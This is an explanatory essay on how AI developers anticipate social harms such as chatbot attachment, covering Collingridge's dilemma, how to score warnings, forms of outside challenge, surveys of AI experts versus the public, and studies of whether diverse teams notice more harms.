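# How AI developers anticipate social impacts, and how outside challenge affects their judgement

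## What it means to anticipate a social impact, and what outside challenge is

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are the companies and research groups that build AI systems, and the people who work for them. Before releasing a system, they have to judge how it will affect its users and the society around them. They can measure in advance how often it answers exam questions correctly, but not what a year of using it will do to a marriage or a school. They therefore rely on judgement, which can be poor in ways they do not notice. One common remedy is to have outsiders question that judgement.

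A social impact is an effect of an AI system on people or institutions, including people who never use it. For example, a developer may build a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, to answer questions and help with writing. Some users come to talk to it every evening, confide in it and miss it when they stop. A few see less of their friends. These are all social impacts, and the last one also affects friends who have never used the chatbot.

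Anticipating a social impact means identifying it, and judging how likely and how serious it is, before it happens. Identifying a possible impact is often easier than judging it. For example, it is easy to suggest that users may become attached to a chatbot, but much harder to estimate whether this will happen to one user in ten or one in a thousand, and whether it will harm them.

Researchers have difficulty establishing harm even when they can study the product itself. In the four-week experiment behind *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking AI raised every measure of attachment, including the sadness users felt when conversations ended, even as its appeal wore off. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented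 characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links are modest and do not establish cause, because the researchers measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, and lonely people may turn to chatbots. There may also be benefits. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which reviews this research, includes a survey in which attachment was associated with higher well-being and also with a less clear sense of self.

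OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had anticipated part of this. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety document about a model that could hold spoken conversations, reported that testers had used phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It left open how likely or serious these effects were and called for more study to define the risk.

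### Unintended and unanticipated

If the chatbot's developer never wanted anyone to become attached to it, the attachment is an unintended consequence. It is also unanticipated if the developer did not foresee it.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences. Most researchers have since switched to "unintended", often as if the words meant the same thing. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *That's important, but*, a study of 20 computer scientists who thought unintended consequences were important but did not proactively look for them. An unanticipated consequence is always unintended, since nobody can intend what they do not foresee, but a developer may foresee an unintended consequence and go ahead anyway.

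Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, show the effect of the confusion in practice. They describe a conversation, a composite of several real ones, between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control. The enthusiast wants a central system that clears the road for ambulances. The scholar raises surveillance, hacking and the long wait that patients will face at the hospital anyway. The enthusiast replies that there are always unintended consequences, which ends the discussion, even though the scholar had just anticipated them while the plans could still change. Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase lets people acknowledge a foreseeable harm while disclaiming responsibility for it.

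The distinction matters for responsibility because each case raises different questions. If a developer did not foresee a harm, the question is whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. If it did foresee the harm, the questions are why it went ahead, what precautions it took and who bore the risk. If people blame developers only for harms they wrote down, developers are safest writing nothing down, or never looking. Do and colleagues avoid this problem by counting consequences that a developer could have foreseen along with those it did foresee.

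Merton also asked why foresight fails. As Parvin and Pollock summarise him, people lack knowledge, make errors (such as assuming that what worked last time will work again), or want the immediate result so much that they do not consider other consequences. OpenAI lacked knowledge. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company did not study its users' emotional attachment until its researchers teamed up with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024. More research can fill gaps in knowledge, but it helps much less when a team has the facts and badly wants to launch.

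### The timing problem

Even a developer with good intentions and a research budget faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

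Attachment to chatbots fits the first half of the dilemma well because it builds up over months, and no test before launch lasts that long. By October 2025, OpenAI could estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The newsletter Platformer calculated that this came to 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

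The second half fits chatbots less well, because a developer can alter the software overnight. OpenAI estimated that one update led to about 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards on emotional reliance. The things that become harder to change over time are mostly outside the software, such as users' habits, the company's income, and users' attachment to the chatbot, since taking away something people are attached to can also hurt them. Outsiders who want a change face further obstacles. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that control takes legal authority and political support as well as technical skill, and Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

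Genus and Stirling return to Collingridge's answers to his dilemma, which people cite far less often than the dilemma itself. Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct, and he wanted people to keep several technical options open so that they never depended on one. He also thought that knowledge about similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they understood a particular technology. Developers had such knowledge available in 2024. By 2022, studies summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* had reported that users of Replika, an earlier chatbot, described it much as they would a friend, and that people in distress or isolation could form attachment bonds with it. A developer could have foreseen the general danger from those studies, though not the 0.15% figure.

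Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, offer the best-known attempt to turn such ideas into a routine. They developed it partly alongside a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four parts:

- Anticipation: exploring what a technology might lead to, intended or not. The aim is a range of possibilities, with no claim to predict which will come true.
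- Reflexivity: researchers, funders and regulators examining their own purposes and assumptions, including why they want the thing at all.
- Inclusion: bringing in people from outside the project, such as members of the public and those whom it may affect.
- Responsiveness: being able to change direction because of what the other three turn up.

A chatbot company could do the first three thoroughly and still release the same product on the same day. Genus and Stirling make this criticism of the whole literature on responsible innovation, which they say contains a lot about dialogue and little about power. They cite critics who complain that public consultations remain marginal while the important commitments are made elsewhere.

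### Scoring a warning

Comparing teams' foresight, or testing whether outsiders improve it, requires measuring it. The simplest way is to record, for each possible harm, whether the developer warned of it and whether it then occurred.

| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Developer warned | Hit: the developer predicted harmful attachment, and users suffered it | False alarm: the developer predicted it, and users were fine |
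| Developer did not warn | Miss: users suffered it, and the developer had said nothing | Correct silence: no warning and no harm |

This gives two numbers, the share of actual harms that the developer warned of and the share of its warnings that came true. Neither means much alone, since a developer can, for example, push the first to 100% by warning of everything.

Good forecasters will also raise many false alarms, because most conceivable harms never happen. OpenAI makes the same point about detecting rare conversations. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, a team considers 200 possible harms, 10 of which will happen. It warns of 8 of those 10, and of 38 of the 190 that will never happen. The team has caught 80% of the real harms, but only 8 of its 46 warnings, about 17%, come true, and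 a busy manager will remember the 38 false alarms.

If the team then acts on its warnings and prevents four of the eight harms, those four count as false alarms in the table. The team has done its job better, but its share of harms caught drops from 80% to 67% (four of the remaining six), and the share of its warnings that come true falls to about 9%. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists public predictions among Merton's reasons why anticipation fails, because people who hear a prediction may behave differently and so keep it from coming true.

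Hindsight distorts the score in the other direction. Once a harm has happened, readers find sentences in old documents that look like warnings and pass over the ones that led nowhere. OpenAI's card of August 2024 is better evidence than anyone's later memory of what they had feared, because it is dated, but it still needs interpreting. OpenAI had allowed for both good and bad effects on users' relationships, and a forecast that covers both can hardly fail. It had also suggested that a human-like voice might make the risk worse. The New York Times reported that when OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst on average. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes what appears to be the same month-long trial as finding some influence of voice or text on emotional dependence, so the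 question is not fully settled. The warning was roughly right about the harm but may have been wrong about its source. Scorers could reasonably disagree about how to classify it, and a company that had acted on it by removing the voice might have achieved very little.

### Outside challenge

Developers are often badly placed to say what effects their systems will have, but others often have to ask them because they know the systems best. Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* points out that someone other than the inventor can usually judge better what an invention will do to people.

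In external challenge, people who are not a developer's employees question or test its work. It takes several forms. In an ethics review, people assess a project's ethical problems before anyone funds, publishes or releases it. Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its faults. An audit systematically tests a system, or a company's practices, against a stated standard or question. An advisory board is a standing group of outside experts whose advice a company does not have to follow. Embedded evaluators belong to an independent organisation but work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems. Companies also run ethics reviews, red teams and audits with their own staff, but these are not external challenge.

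The names say little about how much a given arrangement can achieve. Collingridge's dilemma suggests what to look for instead, since outsiders need knowledge early enough to use it and some way to turn it into control. Four questions cover most of it:

1. What can the outsiders see?
2. When do they see it?
3. What may they publish?
4. Can they stop anything?

The GPT-4o tests show how the answers can differ within a single exercise. OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, including some still in development. This early access was valuable, but it limited what the testers could observe. In the first phase, ten people held single-exchange conversations with the model, and in the last phase, 65 people spoke with it in real time through the phone app. They could observe the model's responses, but not how a year of such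 conversations might affect someone's friendships.

Readers learned of the testers' experience from the card, which OpenAI wrote. Outsiders who write their own reports may have more freedom, unless the company can demand redaction, the removal of information before publication. OpenAI also set the rule for release, which was to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below. The score covered four categories of risk, which did not include emotional attachment. In October 2025, more than a year after the card, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

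## Who builds AI systems and how their views differ from other people's

A company tests for the risks that its staff think of and take seriously. If most of the staff have similar backgrounds and hopes for the technology, they may all overlook the same things. It therefore helps to know who they are and whether they see AI differently from the people it affects.

### The workforce

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics, gives the broadest recent count of AI specialists. The count uses data from Zeki, a data provider that identifies specialists by what they produce, such as research and new models. In 2025 the United States had about 220,500 of these "authors and inventors", more than four times as many as India or Germany, the next largest. Women made up 27.7% of the American group. Saudi Arabia had the highest share of women, at 32.3%, and the ratio of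 men to women has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010.

Zeki's data leave out China. This is a serious gap, because researchers in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with 46 for researchers in the United States.

*AI's fast-growing, lucrative jobs leaving women behind across the globe* (Kishan, 2026) reports on LinkedIn's analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere. Women with AI backgrounds held 13% of executive positions in the AI industry, while women held about 19% of executive positions in other sectors. Recent hiring does not seem to be closing the gap. According to CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom*, women accounted for 26% of US hires into jobs that require AI skills and 50% of hires into other jobs. CBS News also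 reports, citing the Brookings Institution, that women make up 86% of the 6.1 million workers whose jobs are vulnerable to AI and who would struggle to change occupation.

LinkedIn defines an AI company as one where at least a tenth of the jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to The Persistent. This covers far more companies than the few laboratories that train the leading models. None of these sources gives separate figures for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or counts how many staff trained in psychology, sociology or law. Stanford HAI lists specialisms, but these are mostly technical areas such as computer vision and software engineering.

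### What specialists and the public think

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to the public and to AI experts for the Pew Research Center. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Between August and October they also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the US, found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. They could not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the expert population, so those results represent only the experts who replied. The conferences covered policy and ethics as well as engineering, so not all of these experts build AI systems.

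| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
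| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public, but they were as worried about inaccurate information and bias, which are faults in a system's output that a developer can test for. They worried much less about jobs and human connection, where the harm happens in people's lives after release. The public was still uneasy about relationships a year later. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, found that about half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

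Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Similarly, 53% of the men were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% of the women. These comparisons are unadjusted, so part of the difference could come from men and women working in different fields.

Hiring more women would probably bring developers' outlook only a little closer to the public's, because most of the difference between experts and the public is not due to gender. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, the share expecting a positive impact would have dropped from 56% to about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Female experts were three times as likely to expect a positive impact as women in general, of whom 12% did.

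Experts doubt that AI developers consider everyone equally. In a survey by McClain and colleagues, three-quarters of experts said that the people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said the same of women's. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), which includes a survey of more than 5,000 US adults, similarly found that both men and women thought AI development represented men's needs better. Both surveys recorded opinions about design teams rather than observations of them at work.

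The largest of these surveys of specialists comes from University College London (UCL), which published a first report in 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They took some questions from a 2023 government survey of the British public, so the specialists' answers can be roughly compared with the public's.

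Again the groups disagreed most about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. However, both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth, while the public chose worse customer service.

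That ranking can be consistent with the American finding that specialists worry less about human connection, because a person can rank a harm above most others and still not be very concerned about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who grouped people by their views of both risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists perceived both as high, compared with 21% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptics, compared with 25% of the public. Many specialists evidently see large risks but, unlike the sceptics, also expect large benefits.

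Only about 5% of the people the UCL team invited completed the survey. Of those who did, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so company staff, who make the release decisions, are a minority in the sample. Both large surveys date from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### From outlook to foresight

A developer's outlook can influence which harms come to mind, how likely they seem, and whose job it seems to be to deal with them.

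O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men. About 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations named the environment, compared with almost nobody in companies. Very few people mentioned anything like attachment to chatbots. The closest category, attributing human traits to AI, accounted for 0.5% of answers, although some of the 5% who named general effects on society may have had relationships in mind. Yet the same researchers put reduced social interaction fourth when they saw it on a list. The two questions are not equivalent, since one asked for a single greatest worry, but the contrast suggests that specialists will readily accept some harms as real that they would not have brought up themselves. This is a good reason to include other people who will raise those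 harms.

People who have thought of a possible harm still have to judge how likely it is, often with little data to correct them. Their judgement then depends largely on their general view of where AI is heading. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% were most worried about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. A team of people who think AGI is inevitable would probably list quite different risks for a product than a team of people who doubt it.

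Researchers seem to accept responsibility in principle. Two-thirds thought that the people who build an AI system should answer for its effects. But almost a quarter of the written answers were about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all problems with how other people use the technology.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. For harms such as bias, the interviewees most often blamed the data. One said that people build AI out of "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody understands or is responsible for the whole. When two goals conflicted, interviewees consistently thought that people at other institutions should choose between them. Even someone in a senior AI policy job described the role as informing the people who would decide. Among the exceptions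 was an interviewee who had blocked their own company from taking a government contract to automate decisions about university scholarships. The researchers recruited people through online networking events, so the interviews show how professionals reason about responsibility but not how common each view is.

A harm can go unaddressed even on a thoughtful team. An engineer may believe that developers are responsible for their systems and foresee that some users will become dependent on a chatbot, but assume that the policy team is handling it.

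### Who joins an AI company

People who think building very powerful AI is a mistake are unlikely to apply to a company that exists to build it, and employees who come to think so later may leave. The staff of AI companies are therefore not a random sample of the public, or even of AI researchers.

The surveys fit this account. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But these differences could also arise because working at a company, and being paid by it, changes people's minds, or because employees know of precautions that academics never see. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before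 they were hired.

Whatever the cause, the danger is correlated errors, which are mistakes that several people tend to make together. Suppose each of ten employees has an even chance of overlooking a particular harm. If their errors are independent, all ten will overlook it about once in a thousand cases. If they all rely on one assumption that hides the harm half the time, all ten will overlook it half the time, and hiring ten more people who share the assumption will not lower that rate.

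Self-selection can make a company vigilant about some risks rather than complacent. A company that presents itself as protecting the world from dangerous AI will attract people who fear a catastrophe. They may look very carefully for signs of catastrophe but give little thought to lonely users.

Some employees disagree with their industry's practices. In the UCL survey, 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, almost the same as the 47% of academics. Employees can hold a view like this for years without the power to act on it.

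### Do insiders simply see less?

AI company leaders have recently predicted the speed of technical progress better than almost anyone else. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

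Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI solved one of those in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October. Being an AI researcher was therefore not enough to forecast progress accurately. Company leaders had further advantages, since they see unreleased models and set the budgets for the next ones.

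They may also have been lucky in their timing, because people who always predict fast progress look wise when progress is faster than expected. But forecasters overestimated progress on at least one coding benchmark in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the forecasters' median prediction was 88% and the actual score was 81%.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates for when AI would beat top human forecasters on a standard test: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on that test. All three dates appear to have been too late, but on this question the superforecasters, who have direct experience of forecasting, were the closest.

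Inside knowledge does help, but it may not help much outside its own subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers' familiarity with AI puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future, but cautions that their expertise is in AI research. Predicting how a model will affect people is a different task from predicting what it will be able to do.

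People who forecast AI capabilities can extend long trend lines and soon correct their forecasts using new test scores. McClain and colleagues asked experts and members of the public what AI would do over 20 years, but those predictions can't be checked until 2044. Companies can also make a capability forecast come true by spending more on training, but they have much less control over how schools, employers and families use the resulting systems.

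In the survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The experts probably know more than the public about when trucks will be able to drive themselves. But how many drivers lose their jobs, and how soon, also depends on insurers, unions and legislators, and AI researchers may know no more about those groups than anyone else does.

AI's capabilities and its social effects can be loosely linked. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated the technology, but they correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone who had foreseen the technical progress perfectly but assumed that the economy would change just as fast would have done worse on that question.

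A product can also suit most users and still badly hurt a minority. The 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of heightened attachment would barely affect an average satisfaction score. Optimism made company leaders more accurate about capability when progress was fast, but it also gives them little reason to look for harm in such a small group.

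## Whether mixed teams notice more harms

If people with similar backgrounds overlook the same things, a team of people with different backgrounds ought to notice more. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of this idea in a field experiment with about 400 AI engineers. Each engineer worked alone on the same task, writing a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of details found in a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers had, which gave them 8.2 million predictions to check. They also gave the programs applications that were identical except for gender, to see whether that alone changed the prediction.

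Most of the engineers were students on a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the task counted as graded homework. Almost a third of them had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Another 60 were freelancers, who had more experience on average.

The researchers had built a harm into the task. Most of the engineers had to train their programs on skewed data. According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, the people in these data fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women. A program that learns from such data can end up predicting scores for women that are too low. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups, which received:

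- the skewed data and nothing else
- representative data
- the skewed data and a reminder that AI can be biased
- the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for skewed data

They also varied at random how much the engineers stood to gain from accurate predictions.

Representative data reduced bias the most, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. However, most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

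Cowgill and colleagues did not find that women or engineers from ethnic minorities wrote less biased programs than other engineers. Nor did they find this for engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate careers with men. These engineers may still have differed from the others. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people across four groups, which is too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The researchers also could not assign gender or ethnicity at random, as they could with data, so other differences between the engineers may have affected these comparisons.

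The researchers did find that errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to be wrong about the same people in the same direction. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore gave a more accurate result than averaging two men's.

VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* reports that individuals were about equally biased across race and gender, which contradicts its own headline. The men's errors were less independent of one another, so the finding is about groups rather than individuals.

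### Why averaging across groups helps

Averaging several people's estimates of the same thing cancels out some of the error, because some people guess too high and others too low. Averaging cancels out less of the error if they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose that n people make estimates and that each person's errors have variance s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is then:

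s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from adding up the n errors. The variance of their total is n terms of s², one for each person, plus n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error. As the team grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change, so the variance for a large team of similar people approaches a limit that hiring more of them cannot lower.

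In an invented example, a team has ten people, each with an error variance of 1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a group and 0.1 across groups. If all ten come from one group, the variance of their average is 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46. If five come from each of two groups, the ten variances of 1, the 40 ordered pairs within groups at 0.4 each, and the 50 ordered pairs across groups at 0.1 each add up to 31. Dividing by 100 gives a variance of 0.31, about a third lower.

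The variance for a single group cannot fall below 0.40 however many people it includes, so these ten have a lower variance than even a thousand people from one group. The first outsider also reduces the variance the most. With nine people from one group and one from the other, it is about 0.41, which is more than a third of the way from 0.46 to 0.31.

The gain depends on the two groups being about equally good at the task, as the men and women in the experiment were. If the second group's error variance were 2 instead of 1, the mixed team's figure would be back at 0.46, and the company would gain nothing by mixing.

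Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If ten people each predict scores for women that are five points too low, their average will also be five points too low. In the experiment, most of the bias came from the data, which men and women had in common, so averaging men's and women's predictions could make them more accurate without removing that bias. Similarly, if a company's staff all joined because they expected AI to do a great deal of good, the men and women among them may underestimate the same harms.

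Noticing a harm differs from estimating a number because one person can be enough to alert a team, if the others listen. The ten employees shared an assumption that hid a harm half the time. If five of them instead held a different assumption that independently hid it just as often, all ten would miss it only a quarter of the time. Cowgill and colleagues did not test this. Their engineers did not confer, and the "teams" were averages that the researchers calculated afterwards.

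### Pairs who worked together

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) put 54 computing students into 27 random pairs and described to them an imaginary bank that planned to use AI to assess loan applications. Each pair spent about an hour discussing 24 proposed features and had to agree on a priority for each, from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high). One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Another would consider other kinds of evidence about customers with little credit history. Three outside reviewers had agreed beforehand that eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral.

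Afterwards, the students privately filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers used it to compare 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both were heterosexual.

| Average number of features per pair | At least one LGBTQIA+ student | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features rejected (rated 1, out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (rated 4, out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
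| Both kinds of correct decision (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors: fair features rejected or harmful ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| Fair features rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Harmful features rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |

Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student rejected almost one more harmful feature than other pairs did, but they gave top priority to fewer of the fair features. On the two counts combined, their advantage was less than half a feature out of 16.

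These students may have been quicker to see discrimination, or they may have given lower scores in general, which would also produce more rejections of harmful features and fewer top marks for fair ones. The ratings of the eight neutral features could help separate these explanations, but the paper's table of results omits them.

The difference in errors is tiny and may not exist. Each pair had 16 features to get right or wrong, so subtracting the other ratings from 16 also gives the number of errors. The result is 2.23 for pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student and 2.21 for the others, which reverses the published order.

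Magalhães and colleagues did not use an inferential test, a calculation of how often chance alone would produce differences this large. They thought the sample was too small for one, and they treat the results as trends that others should try to replicate. (The paper nevertheless describes the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", which only such a test could establish.)

Even a large and reliable difference would be hard to interpret. The researchers paired the students at random but classified the pairs later, choosing sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into two groups of similar size. They had good reason to wait, since asking students to disclose their sexual orientation beforehand would have been an ethical problem. But the two groups may also have differed in gender, experience or interest in fairness. A pair of two LGBTQIA+ students also counted as diverse,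 so the comparison was between pairs that included an LGBTQIA+ student and pairs that did not. It therefore cannot show whether putting different people together helps.

The students' written comments fit the researchers' interpretation better than the scores do. Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student wrote more about inclusion and said they reached agreement through debate. The other pairs more often described smooth discussions and weighed fairness against profit. But one pair with an LGBTQIA+ student also wrote about increasing the bank's profit, and four of the heterosexual pairs preferred not to comment, which left less to compare.

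In the experiment, 13 pairs of students were more willing to reject harmful features but slower to advocate for fair ones, although the paper's title says that diversity promotes fairness. The experiment could not establish why.

### What people on mixed teams report

Students discussing an imaginary bank for an hour have little at stake and no users to learn from. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) examines real projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The researchers interviewed 22 people and collected written answers from three more in June and early July 2024. The participants worked on four projects: a sign language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company.

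The researchers sorted the answers into six ways that diversity helped a team: it brought in perspectives that helped people identify bias, encouraged empathy with users, drew attention to systemic discrimination, made decisions more inclusive, combined different kinds of expertise, and acted as a general safeguard. These categories overlap a good deal and are less informative than the examples.

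The clearest example concerns deaf colleagues. One interviewee said having a deaf person on the team led it to reconsider how people would interact with the product. Another said a colleague from the deaf community had "completely changed the way we worked". A third thought the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem without deaf people. In another case, a team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, and other visible skin conditions that standard models had not represented.

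Interviews like these can show how a colleague's experience might change a design, which a count of biased predictions cannot. A deaf person would quite plausibly notice things about a sign-language product that hearing engineers had missed. But the interviewees could not know how the same project would have gone with a different team, or which harms their own team never noticed.

They also had reasons to answer positively. The researchers knew their identities, and the questions were about reducing bias, which most people regard as good. None reported conflict on a mixed team, although other studies have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers that seemed socially acceptable.

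A second paper from the same company adds little independent evidence. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists "homogeneous team composition" among six warning signs that a project may produce biased software, along with unbalanced data and improvised testing. Its projects, dates and number of participants match those of the interview study, though the researchers also observed the company's internal messages and read project documents. De Souza Santos and Magalhães also worked on the pair experiment, so much of this recent evidence that mixed teams notice more harms comes from one small group of researchers.

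### Adding other disciplines

Companies and funders often hope that social scientists will notice what engineers miss. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) examined over 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They worked out each author's discipline from earlier publications. They also trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences and used it to find sentences about ethics or society in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

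In papers by teams that included social scientists or humanists, 20.9% of these sentences were societal, compared with 7.8% in papers by computer scientists alone. (Markus and colleagues categorized teams that also had natural scientists or medical researchers separately, and those teams' percentages fell in between.) The main research question was about a societal issue in 35% of the papers by teams with social scientists or humanists and 8% of the papers by computer scientists alone.

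Over the same period, however, computer-science-only teams came to produce most of the field's societal writing. Their share of all societal sentences rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The share from the remaining teams, which all included natural scientists or medical researchers, stayed at about a quarter.

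Both findings can be true because one is about the content of an average paper, while the other also depends on how many papers each kind of team writes. Teams of computer scientists wrote most of the papers throughout, and their share of papers hardly changed. Their share of societal content rose because they wrote about society more over time and because teams with social scientists or humanists wrote a shrinking share of the papers.

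Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. Conferences had begun to ask for statements about social impact, and the field was moving from basic methods to applications. Some of the change may also reflect how researchers are classified, since someone who studies society with computational tools and publishes mainly in computer science would count as a computer scientist.

A paper's topic can influence both who joins the team and what the paper contains. A team that wants to study hate speech is more likely to invite a political scientist, and its paper will discuss society whoever writes it. The gap between 20.9% and 7.8% is therefore not enough to conclude that adding a social scientist makes a team think more about society.

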